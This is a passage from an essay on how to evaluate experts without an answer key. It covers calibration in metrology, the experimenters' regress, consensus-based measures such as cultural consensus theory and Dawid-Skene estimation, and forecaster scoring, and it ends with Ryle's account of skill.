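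Closeness to the group's average did better in both tasks. The participants could do the tasks reasonably well and were all aiming at the same target, so their average landed near it. Weiss and colleagues recommend substituting consensus for correct answers only under such conditions.

The process model was meant to capture how the students got their answers. If a student really adds two numbers, replacing 24 with 64 on the left should raise the answer by the same amount whatever the number on the right. If the student multiplies, the increase should be proportional to the number on the right. Weiss and colleagues measured how far each student's answers departed from these patterns. Most students followed the right rule most of the time, so the measure barely distinguished better students from worse ones. It also did not significantly predict the index (0.37).

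Random errors can improve the apparent fit, because they hide departures from the pattern. On the hardest multiplications, the model fitted one of the least successful students better than one of the most successful, although the weaker student's average error was about nine times as large. This is a poor result for one method of studying process, but it is weak evidence against examining inner reasoning in general, because the researchers inferred the rule from the answers and did not observe how anybody calculated.

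The index agreed much more closely with a different measure of accuracy, the correlation between a student's answers and the correct ones. A student whose answers are all exactly 10 percent too low still has a perfect correlation. When Weiss and colleagues ranked the students by this measure, the order matched the CWS ranking at 0.86. So in this experiment the index mostly reflected whether a student's answers rose and fell with the correct ones, and was less informative about how close they were.

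### Controllers, ergonomists and pilots

In fields without an answer key, researchers have checked whether the index changes with things that ought to affect expert performance. Weiss and colleagues describe a 2005 study of simulated air traffic control by Shanteau and others, in which the index fell as the number of aircraft rose. The index also kept rising over the training sessions, long after the numbers of accidents and intrusion errors had stopped improving. This is an advantage over counting failures, which cannot show further progress once failures are rare.

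But the researchers first had to find out which behaviour to measure. They eventually chose the time aircraft took to pass through the controller's sector, and seeing why that is a good measure takes knowledge of the job. Another study in the same review found that professional ergonomists had a higher index than ergonomics students and members of other professions when judging patients' risk of arm and hand disorders.

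The evidence on pilots is mixed. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of weather scenarios. Flight experience was unrelated to the index, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

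A person can be consistent simply by remembering the earlier answer. In a second study, with only qualified pilots, Pauley and colleagues added a task designed to make the pilots rely less on memory, and this time more experienced pilots tended to have a higher index. They concluded that the new procedure was probably more valid because its results matched flight experience. That may be right, but Weiss and colleagues warn that it is risky to treat experience as expertise. They also admit that research on the index has to begin by presuming who the experts are, which is circular.

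Weiss and colleagues call a high index necessary but not sufficient for good performance, since a teacher who grades essays by length would also get one. *Who's the Best?* (2014), a later paper on the index, therefore adds validity as a third property that instruments and expert judges share, and accepts that establishing validity requires ground truth.

The index makes more sense as a way to find judges worth calibrating. Once someone discovers that C has the scale upside down, they can correct C's ratings by subtracting each from 11, which gives exactly A's ratings. No such correction would fix B's ratings, because B's two ratings of one patient differ by more than B's average ratings of any two patients.

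### What calibrating an instrument involves

Instrument calibration begins where the CWS index stops, because it compares readings with known values. In the simplest case the relation is a straight line:

reading = a + b × true value

NIST's *Instrument calibration over a regime*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, models an instrument's reading as a + b × the true value, plus measurement error. The instrument is already calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose instead that a thermometer reads 1 in melting ice and 103 in water boiling at 100 °C. Then a is 1 and b is 1.02, so a reading of 52 means (52 − 1)/1.02, or 50 °C. The user can correct the bias this way without opening the thermometer. Because a line fits any two points, a careful laboratory would also test temperatures in between to see whether a straight line is right.

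The known values come from reference standards, such as a certified weight. A workshop compares its weights with those of a calibration laboratory, which compares its own with those of a national institute, and so on up to a primary standard. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this chain traceability. Each link adds uncertainty, so the reference needs to be more accurate than what it checks. According to Electronic Design's *The Evolving Science of Accuracy in the 21st Century*, many industries want the reference to be four times as accurate as the specification they are testing.

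A measurement result also includes an estimate of its possible error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object whose mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68 percent. Sources of that uncertainty include variation between repeated readings, imperfect corrections, and vagueness about what is being measured.

Finally, instruments drift. NIST's *Type A evaluations for calibration designs* requires laboratories to allow for changes in the measurement process over time, which older calculations often ignored. Racette, Lang and colleagues (2002) note in *Experimental Investigations of Non-Stationary Properties In Radiometer Receivers* that radiometers, which measure radiation, need periodic recalibration because their response fluctuates.

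### Black boxes and knowledge of the workings

The thermometer calculation treats the instrument as a black box, using only its input and output. This is common practice. *The Process of Transforming an Advanced Lab Course* (2012) describes a physics course in which students model a measuring device as a function that connects an input to an output. A white-box model instead describes how the device's parts produce the reading. Metrologists use both kinds, as well as grey-box models in between (*Modelling of measuring systems*, 2024).

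A steel tape measure expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 10-metre tape that is correct at 20 °C is 1.8 mm too long at 35 °C and gives readings that are slightly too short. A user can correct for this by testing the tape on a known length at many temperatures and recording the errors, or by calculating the correction from the equation for thermal expansion. The two methods should agree within the tested temperatures, but only the equation gives a correction for a day colder than any tested.

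*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for models of physical devices. A black-box model only fits the data, while a white-box model also holds beyond the measured range, to the extent that its structure and parameters are right. A wrong theory of how the device works can therefore lead to confident errors outside that range. The paper describes a model, supplied by an AI agent, that reproduced every measurement but created energy, which is physically impossible. Nobody could have found this fault by checking the model against the measurements alone.

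The philosopher Eran Tal argues that calibration always involves a model of the measurement process. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013), he explains that these models range from simple black boxes to detailed analytical ones, and that the choice of model affects what result a reading supports. Someone who calibrates a tape measure without recording the temperature has assumed that temperature makes no difference. Someone who models the tape's expansion will get a different length from the same reading. On Tal's account, black-box calibration and modelling the workings differ in how much of the workings the model includes, and even black-box calibration relies on assumptions about which conditions matter.

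Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, goes further and argues that reference standards are useful for calibration but not necessary. For example, physicists have no better clock with which to check the best clock in the world. They can instead work out what would make it run fast or slow, such as magnetic fields or heat radiation, correct for each effect and estimate the remaining uncertainty. They can then test whether different clocks, with different corrections, give compatible results.

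*Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Venner, 2022) summarises a chapter by Tal in which accuracy depends on coherence between models of this kind, and correlated readings are not enough. Two clocks in the same warm room might agree perfectly and both be wrong for the same reason.

If Tal is right, the lack of an answer key in a field does not rule out calibrating its experts. However, in the clock example, knowledge of how the clock works replaces the standard, and judging experts only by their output leaves out that kind of knowledge.

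### Error or a different quantity

When two instruments disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. According to Tal, the physicist Percy Bridgman at first took the extreme position that length was whatever a particular measuring operation gave. A ruler and a timed electromagnetic pulse therefore measured, strictly speaking, two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". This position removes the disagreement, but it also makes it impossible for an operation to give a wrong answer.

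Metrologists usually start by assuming that the instruments measure the same quantity. They correct each result for known effects and compare the remaining gap with the uncertainties. If these are u₁ and u₂ and the errors are independent, a common rule treats the results as compatible when the gap is no larger than:

2√(u₁² + u₂²)

*Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) discusses oral thermometers and infrared forehead thermometers. If their uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, two readings are compatible when they differ by no more than about 0.45 degrees. Readings of 37.0 and 36.7 are therefore compatible, but 37.0 and 35.8 are not.

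If the gap is too large, either the infrared thermometer reads low or the forehead is cooler than the inside of the body. A model of how skin loses heat predicts a larger gap for a patient who has just come in from the cold. If the gap is larger for such patients, it is sensible to conclude that the infrared thermometer measures skin temperature correctly and that its reading needs a further correction to estimate internal temperature.

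Sometimes two instruments disagree and theory shows that neither is faulty. An atomic clock at an altitude of 1,650 metres gains nearly 6 microseconds a year on an identical clock at sea level. General relativity predicts this difference, because time passes slightly faster higher up. Someone who knew only the readings might think one of the clocks was wrong.

There is no neutral way to make this choice. Drawing on case studies at NIST, Tal argued in his dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), that claims about error and about which quantity an instrument measures depend on a choice of idealised model. In practice, scientists prefer the combination of models and corrections that best fits their other knowledge and predicts new readings. Jalloh points out that experimenters therefore have to assume the instruments measure the same quantity to look for errors, although the comparison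 was supposed to establish that the new instrument measures the right thing.

Jalloh thinks that scientists can sometimes test the assumption by checking whether the two quantities have the same physical dimension, which a length and a mass, for example, do not. This check is useful and doesn't require a detailed model of either instrument, but it rules out only some mistakes. It can't distinguish skin temperature from internal temperature, because both have the same dimension.

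The same ambiguity affects doctors A and C. If C took the scale to mean how healthy the patients were, both may be excellent judges who answered different questions. Asking C would be the easiest way to find out. The CWS index cannot show which scale a doctor used, because it measures only how well the doctor separates the patients on some scale.

### The experimenters' regress

Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Scientists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether the waves were there, and they needed a good detector to find that out. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins contrasted the case with building lasers, an example of science in its normal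 phase, where people can see whether the laser works.

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by putting in artificial pulses of known energy and showed that the detectors could pick them up. Collins replied that this does not break the circle, because it assumes the pulses resemble real gravitational waves closely enough. Weber preferred a method of data analysis that was worse at finding the pulses, and he could argue that the real signals had a different form. Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that, on Collins's view, calibration alone cannot validate the results, and scientists end the argument through an agreement that comes from outside the experimental procedures.

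The philosopher Allan Franklin answered that calibration is a reasonable strategy for validating results and that the physicists had good grounds for their decision. In addition to the evidence from the artificial pulses, the critics had tried Weber's method of analysis on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had also reported matching signals in two sets of data that, because of a mix-up over clock times, came from periods four hours apart. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

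Franklin and colleagues give a simpler example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer relies on mercury expanding. But a scientist can first calibrate it against a gas thermometer, which keeps the gas at constant volume and so does not depend on expansion.

Franklin has the better argument about Weber, since several different kinds of evidence pointed the same way. But Collins is right that somebody has to judge whether a test signal is similar enough to the real thing. In the thermometer example, scientists can make that judgment because they know how both instruments work.

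The test questions in Cooke's classical model play the same role as the artificial pulses. An expert who does badly on them can raise Weber's objection that the test was unlike the real question. The scores cannot show whether that objection is fair or just an excuse.

### How far the comparison applies to experts

Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013), in *Calibration*, found that writers on the subject had already applied the idea of calibration to people, including scientists who read the same dial differently. Comparing people to instruments works best when their bias is steady. Suppose a builder's estimator has quoted on 36 finished jobs, and the quotes averaged 80 percent of the final cost, typically varying by 12 percentage points around that average. The average is then uncertain by only about 12/√36, or 2 points.

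If an estimator's quotes tend to be 80% of the final cost, a client can divide the next quote by 0.8, so that £80,000 becomes £100,000, without learning whether the estimator forgets the scaffolding or underestimates the labour. A well-known philosophical thought experiment imagines a man with a thermometer implanted in his head who reports temperatures without knowing why, and his reports could be corrected in the same way. Correcting the quote doesn't reduce the variation between jobs. About two times in three, the final cost would be between £87,000 and £118,000, and narrowing that range might well require finding out what the estimator gets wrong.

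The client can make the correction only because the final costs of 36 jobs are known. The fields for which Weiss and Shanteau designed their index have no reference standard. Another expert can be used instead, but a second magistrate is unlikely to be four times as accurate as the first and may share the same bias.

Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires. One common way to calibrate them is the Rasch model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, then:

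ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Psychologists find the difficulties that best fit people's answers and use them to estimate ability. A good fit shows that the questionnaire gives orderly, repeatable results, but it does not establish what the questionnaire measures. For example, a test of English comprehension might partly measure patience. To find out what a test measures, psychologists compare it with other tests of the same ability and draw on theories of what that ability involves. Similarly, a high CWS index does not establish what an expert's judgments measure.

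Unlike a kitchen scale, people also respond to being tested. If the estimator hears about the 20 percent shortfall and starts quoting correctly, a client who keeps dividing by 0.8 will overestimate costs by 25 percent. Recalibration can correct slow, steady drift, but an expert may change suddenly, and in response to the calibration itself. Memory is another problem, as the pilots showed, though not for an AI model that starts each run afresh.

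Experts may also adjust their judgments to get a good score. A magistrate who knew that an assessor was using the CWS index could sentence every thief by the value of the stolen goods alone. The magistrate would score well, because different cases would get different sentences and the same case would always get the same one, but the sentences would ignore whether anyone was hurt. The students and golfers in the 2009 experiments had never heard of the index and were trying to be accurate, so those correlations are evidence about people with no reason to manipulate it.

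The conditions of use are also harder to specify for a judge than for a steel tape. Engineers know that temperature and tension affect a tape, and they can measure both. A judge's answers might depend on tiredness, the order of the cases or who is watching, and nobody has a complete list of such factors. Weiss and colleagues say that anyone using the index must be willing to assume that judgments made at different moments are comparable, and they accept that some tasks can be done meaningfully only once.

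A tape measure's certificate can state that its corrections hold between 0 and 40 °C. An assessor testing a magistrate could similarly report the kinds of case used, the time of day and the hours the magistrate had already worked. But without some idea of how the magistrate decides on a sentence, the assessor would not know which of these conditions the test result depends on, or whether the report omits an important one.

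## The case for judging experts by their agreement with others

A single colleague is a poor standard for checking an expert, but a group of colleagues can be a good one even if none of them is outstanding. Suppose a mixed group of people takes a quiz about tennis. Those who play will mostly give the same answers because they know the rules, while those who have never played will guess and get different questions wrong. Someone who knows nothing about tennis could therefore find the players by looking for people whose answers agree.

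Romney and colleagues use tennis to introduce their theory of cultural knowledge and describe fieldwork by the anthropologist James Boster that relied on the same idea. Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them what kind each plant was. The people who agreed most with others also tended to repeat their own answers when he tested them again, as people who know their plants would. Boster concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge, and by this measure women knew more about manioc than men did.

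### Why accurate judges agree more

For yes-or-no questions, a short calculation shows when this works. Take one judge who is right with probability p and another who is right with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their answers are conditionally independent, meaning that they are related only through the truth, the chance that they agree is:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(2q − 1)

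Agreement rises with p only if 2q − 1 is positive, which means q must be above one half. The same formula gives a judge's average agreement with a panel if q is the average accuracy of the other members. Agreement still rises with p when some of those members are worse than chance, as long as their average accuracy is above one half.

| Average accuracy of the others | Agreement of a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement of a judge who is right 60% of the time |
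|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The better judge agrees more often with colleagues who are right 70 percent of the time, but less often with colleagues who are right 40 percent of the time. If the colleagues do no better than a coin toss, agreement is unrelated to skill. Even when colleagues are right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points in accuracy between two judges shrinks to 12 points in agreement. If colleagues were right only 55 percent of the time, it would shrink to 3 points.

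A large panel can still come close to replacing the answer key. Suppose 70 percent of the panel get each question right. A judge will agree with about 70 percent of the panel on each question the judge gets right and about 30 percent on each one the judge gets wrong. A judge who gets 20 out of 25 questions right will average 62 percent agreement, and one who gets 15 right will average 54 percent. An assessor could rank the two correctly without knowing the answers, though only because this example makes every question equally hard.

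Kurvers and colleagues, who derived this result, also simulated groups of ten judges under worse conditions, with as few as ten questions and with errors that coincided to varying degrees with those of an "opinion leader". When the average accuracy was above one half, the judges who agreed most with the others were still generally the most accurate. The link disappeared only when there were very few questions and the judges' errors coincided as much as possible. It can also fail when some groups of judges share errors more than others do, a case these simulations did not include.

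### Tests on doctors, forecasters and students

Kurvers and colleagues then took four existing datasets for which the correct answers later became available. For the mammograms, the answers came from following the women for up to two years, and for the skin lesions, from laboratory examination of the tissue. The table shows how closely the ranking by agreement matched the ranking by accuracy.

| Task | Judges | Questions | Rank correlation |
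|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Spotting melanoma, a skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 images | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 members of the Good Judgment Project | 94 events | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 pairs | 0.84 |

The way the researchers measured accuracy may partly explain the weaker result for breast cancer. Only 27 of the 155 women had the disease. The researchers averaged the share of cancers found and the share of healthy women cleared, so that radiologists could not score well by never suspecting cancer. But agreement counted every mammogram equally, so a radiologist who called nobody back for further tests would agree with colleagues about most of the healthy women while having an accuracy of only 50 percent.

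These correlations compare agreement and accuracy on the same cases, but someone choosing an expert needs to know how accurate that expert will be on new ones. The researchers therefore also picked judges by their agreement on one set of cases and measured their accuracy on another. The judges they picked did better than average in all four tasks, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to choose them reliably.

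The same approach worked for choosing groups of three that decide by majority vote. Groups whose members often agreed beat groups whose members often disagreed, despite the common advice to seek diversity in group decisions. They did better because their members were individually better. The majority of three independent judges is right on 65 percent of questions if each judge is right 60 percent of the time, and on 97 percent if each is right 90 percent of the time.

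But agreement correlated with accuracy only on questions that most of the judges got right. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma that nearly everyone else misses will score lower on agreement as a result. Kurvers and colleagues accept that their method finds people who do well overall, but not those who solve the cases that most judges get wrong. A hospital that wanted someone to give second opinions on puzzling lesions would need another way to choose.

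### Estimating skill and the answer key together

Agreeing with a good judge is better evidence of skill than agreeing with a poor one, but a simple average of agreement rates counts both equally. An assessor who knew how good each judge was could give the better ones more weight. In cultural consensus theory, Romney and colleagues estimate these weights from the judges' answers alone.

The theory makes three assumptions. One set of correct answers applies to everybody, people's answers are conditionally independent, and each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the chance of knowing the answer to any question on the list. Someone who does not know guesses among the L possible answers. The chance of a correct answer is then:

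D + (1 − D)/L

Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ always match when both know the answer. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match by luck one time in L. So the share of questions on which they match, M, should be about:

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

On a true-false test L is 2, and the equation becomes D₁D₂ = 2M − 1. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people make three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second person match on 77 percent of questions, the first and third on 72.5 percent, and the second and third on 65 percent. The products of their competences are then 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first person's competence, 0.81. The three competences are therefore 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the three people are right 95, 80 and 75 percent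 of the time.

The same rates of agreement would also arise if the three people were right only 5, 20 and 25 percent of the time. The theory rules this out by assuming that nobody does worse than guessing.

With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, and sampling error means that no set of competences fits them all exactly. The analyst chooses the set that fits best. The next step is to work out the answers, giving more weight to the more competent people. Suppose the first person answers "true" to a question and the other two answer "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "true" are:

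(0.95/0.05) × (0.20/0.80) × (0.25/0.75) = 1.58

That is a probability of 61 percent, so the best of the three narrowly outvotes the other two.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at a student union in California. The students answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge, and the competences estimated from how often their answers matched correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The estimated key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It was wrong on whether the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most students wrongly marked true. With only four students, two good and two poor, the estimated key was still right on 37 questions. On two university psychology exams, the estimated competences correlated at 0.98 and 0.89 with the real ones.

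The number of people needed depends on how much they know. If the assumptions hold, nine people with an average competence of 0.7 should be enough to settle 95 percent of true-false questions with at least 99 percent confidence, while at an average of 0.5 it would take 23.

An analyst can partly check the assumptions, because if they hold, differences in competence should explain nearly all of the pattern in whose answers match. In a Guatemalan town, Susan Weller asked about two dozen people to classify 27 diseases, first as contagious or not and then as needing hot or cold medicine. For contagion, one factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the next only 8 percent, which fits the theory. For hot and cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no shared set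 of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

In this theory, the "correct" answer is the one the culture holds. Of the 24 people who answered the questions about contagion, 17 said polio was not contagious. That may be the right answer to a question about local beliefs, but polio does spread from person to person. The student test and the exams are better evidence about expertise because their answer keys did not depend on what the students thought.

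### Separate error rates for each kind of mistake

A single competence figure cannot describe a doctor who seldom misses an illness but often sees one that is not there. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already devised a method that gives every judge a separate rate for each kind of mistake. They developed it for medical records in which nobody knows the patient's true answer. It works by going back and forth between two estimates:

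1. Make a first guess at the truth about each patient, for example by taking the majority's answer.
2. Treat that guess as the answer key, and work out how common each condition is and how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each condition is for every patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka, a crowdsourcing company that offers the method as software, describes one iteration as an "E-step", which estimates the truth, and an "M-step", which estimates the errors. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the current error estimates for three doctors are as follows:

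| Doctor | Says "ill" when the patient is ill | Says "ill" when the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 90% | 30% |
| Iqbal | 60% | 5% |
| Jones | 80% | 20% |

Hall and Jones call a patient ill, and Iqbal calls the patient well. The chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.288, if the patient is ill, and 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.057, if the patient is well. The probability of illness is therefore 0.288/(0.288 + 0.057), or 83 percent. When the method recalculates the error rates, Iqbal's answer counts as 0.83 of a missed illness and 0.17 of a correct all-clear.

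This method can use answers even from someone who has the labels backwards, as doctor C did with the severity scale. If a doctor consistently writes "ill" for well patients and "well" for ill ones, and enough colleagues do not, the doctor's estimated error rates will be near 100 percent. The calculation then in effect reverses the doctor's answers. A simple count of agreement would rank this doctor last and make no use of the information in the answers.

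The first guess matters, however, because swapping "ill" and "well" for every patient, and changing the error rates to match, would fit the doctors' answers just as closely. An analyst who starts from the majority's answer assumes that the majority is usually right.

Other models use the same principle for rankings. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 students to rank items such as US presidents by date and cities by population. The students also predicted the final order of teams in an American football season and contestants in a reality show. The model assumes that all the students draw on the same underlying order, with different amounts of random error, and it estimates each student's error from the rankings alone.

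On the eight tasks, these estimates had correlations with accuracy of between 0.40 and 0.95. The correlation was at most 0.31 for the students' ratings of their own knowledge beforehand, and at most 0.61 for their confidence afterwards. But the model estimated each student's error from the same list used to measure accuracy. The correlations therefore show that the estimates could identify who had done well on that list, which is easier than predicting who will do well on the next one.

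### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

When experts give probabilities, an assessor can compare them with the pooled forecast of the crowd. The simplest consensus score is the Brier score with the crowd's probability, c, in place of the outcome:

Consensus score = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

If the crowd gives an event a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 60 percent adds 0.01 to the sum and one who says 20 percent adds 0.25. As with the Brier score, lower is better. An assessor can calculate the score as soon as everyone has submitted a forecast, even if the event is decades away.

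Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared this score with other ways of finding good forecasters, using data on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, then checked how well a score from one half predicted accuracy on the other. For traits such as intelligence, which do not depend on the split, they calculated the correlation with accuracy. The table omits the sign of each correlation.

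| What the researchers measured | Size of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Consensus score from all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Consensus score from first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Size of changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 |
| How often the person updated | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence, from reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
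| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

A scored track record was the best guide, followed by closeness to the crowd. The correlation was still 0.52 using only first forecasts, which an organiser would have on the day people first answered. This matters because people who kept revising might have ended up near the crowd simply by following the same news. Closeness to the crowd also remained useful in a statistical model that already included accuracy on other questions. In that model, the people expected to do best were close to the crowd but gave probabilities relatively near 0 or 100 percent.

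Entrants needed a bachelor's degree, so the figure for education compares only graduates with and without a further degree. It does not show that education makes no difference to forecasting. The figure for self-rated expertise is harder to discount, because people differed consistently in how expert they thought they were, yet their ratings had no relation to their accuracy.

Better tests of reasoning may also close the gap with consensus scores. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a later preprint, describes a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, but the test includes some real forecasting questions. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, puts the share at over 60 percent for the whole test and about 40 percent for the reasoning tasks alone. A consensus score that has a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy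 explains 36 percent. The studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good reasoning test might do about as well as a consensus score.

### Choosing forecasters before anything has happened

In most forecasting tournaments, people answer different questions on different days, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) avoided this problem by having everyone forecast the same events at the same times. The events concerned politics, the economy and Covid-19. The study had five rounds, three weeks apart, and 175 people completed all of them.

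One of the scores in the study was the Brier score that a forecaster should expect if the crowd's probabilities are right. The formula is the earlier one for an expected score, with the crowd's probability in place of the forecaster's belief:

Expected Brier score = (f − c)² + c(1 − c)

In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk about the study, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho illustrate this with a student who sees a 15 percent chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year. A group of experts puts the chance at 25 percent. The student's expected Brier score is 0.01 + 0.1875, or about 0.20. The second term depends only on the experts' estimate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the question at the same time. The expected Brier score therefore ranks them in the same order as the simpler consensus score.

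Over the whole study, the expected scores correlated at 0.66 with the real Brier scores. The researchers also divided 11 of the questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group predicted real scores on the other with an average correlation of 0.43, almost as well as real scores on the first group did.

The researchers then chose the person with the best expected score after each round and tracked that person's performance in later rounds. This one forecaster was about as accurate as the average of a much larger group. The same person came first every time, which might have been luck, so they also drew people at random from the top 50. The advantage for single forecasters and small groups remained.

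Most of the benefit came from avoiding people who made large errors. The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating the good from the excellent, and choosing people this way did not produce forecasts more accurate than the crowd's. A forecaster who knows something the crowd does not will have to disagree with it, and so will get a worse consensus score. Consensus scores are therefore more useful for finding someone who can substitute for the crowd than someone who can outperform it.

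### How a crowd can measure skill with less noise than the outcome

A score based on the outcome of an uncertain event depends partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and Elena forecasts 70 percent while Felix forecasts 40 percent. Elena is the better forecaster. If the event happens, she scores 0.09 and Felix scores 0.36, where lower is better. But 30 percent of the time the event does not happen, and then Felix gets the better score, 0.16 to Elena's 0.49.

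Elena's lead averages 0.09 over many such questions, but it typically varies by about 0.27 from one question to the next. Her average lead would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 40 independent questions.

Now suppose a crowd puts the chance at 65 percent. Measured against the crowd's forecast, Elena scores 0.0025 and Felix 0.0625, regardless of the eventual outcome. The crowd is slightly wrong, but any crowd forecast above 55 percent, the midpoint between Elena's and Felix's forecasts, would still put Elena ahead.

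*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a recent preprint, uses a simulation to show conditions under which the crowd's average is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome. In a study with 894 participants, scores based on other people's forecasts also measured ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

Atanasov and Himmelstein, however, found that accuracy predicted later accuracy better than consensus scores did (0.74 against 0.60). Which works better probably depends on the crowd, the events and the number of questions. A crowd helps most when events are very uncertain and few have resolved. If an event's true chance is 99 percent, luck has little effect on the outcome, so the crowd has little noise to remove. Luck also averages out as outcomes accumulate, but a crowd's shared bias does not. If a crowd leaned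 towards Felix's view on every question, adding questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Asking people what others will say

Forecasters who know that an assessor will compare them with the crowd can expect the best consensus score by stating what they think the crowd will say, even if they believe something else. The Good Judgment Project scored people on outcomes, so its forecasters had no such incentive, and consensus scores might predict accuracy less well if prizes depended on them. One solution is to ask people to predict the crowd's forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues found that these predictions can also be used to evaluate forecasters, who can expect the best score on this task by answering honestly.

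Drazen Prelec and colleagues use people's predictions about each other to find correct answers that most people miss. As MIT explains, they ask people for the right answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 60 percent of a group say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40 percent say Canberra, but the average prediction is that 75 percent will say Sydney. Canberra is more popular than predicted, so the method correctly picks it. People who know that the capital is Canberra often know that others get it wrong, while people who say Sydney seldom suspect that there is another answer. The method can therefore help when the majority is wrong, but only if enough people in the group know the answer.

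## Behaviourism and whether expertise is more than performance

Brier scores, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index and consensus scores are all ways of judging experts by what they do. Relying on them can therefore seem to require behaviourism, the philosophical view that having a mind or a skill consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. If it did, philosophers' strong objections to behaviourism would also count against scoring experts.

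### Three claims about behaviour

It is easy to run together three different claims:

- Behaviour is good evidence of expertise.
- Behaviour is the only usable evidence of expertise.
- Expertise is nothing more than a disposition to perform well.

An organiser who picks forecasters by their Brier scores only has to assume that behaviour is good evidence of expertise. Someone who insists on judging by outputs alone has to assume, at most, that behaviour is the only usable evidence. Neither has to say what expertise is, just as a doctor can diagnose a fever with a thermometer without believing that a fever is nothing but a high reading.

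Even if expertise were only a disposition to answer questions well, that would not justify ignoring inner reasoning. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, but an engineer can find out that a pane is brittle by studying its structure, without striking it. Similarly, a disposition to answer well covers questions that nobody has asked yet, and knowing how an expert reasons might help predict those answers. A behaviourist can therefore have good reason to examine how an expert reasons. It is also consistent to choose experts by their scores while thinking that expertise is much more than performance.

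### Ryle's account of skill

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) makes the classic case for treating skill as a disposition. His views led others to call him a "logical behaviourist", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)* (2017).

Ryle attacked the idea that a mind is a private place behind the body, which only its owner can observe. He called this the Ghost in the Machine. If it were true, he argued, nobody could tell whether another person's remarks were sensible or silly, because the difference would lie in hidden causes. But teachers, employers and magistrates make such judgments every day and know how to correct them, so they must be relying on things they can observe.

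He also rejected what he called the "intellectualist legend", in which a skilled person first considers a rule and then follows it, as if a chef had to recite the recipe silently before cooking. His main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first thought intelligently about how to do it.
2. Thinking about how to do something is also an act, and people do it well or badly.
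3. So that thinking is intelligent only if more intelligent thinking came before it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody could ever act intelligently. But people do.

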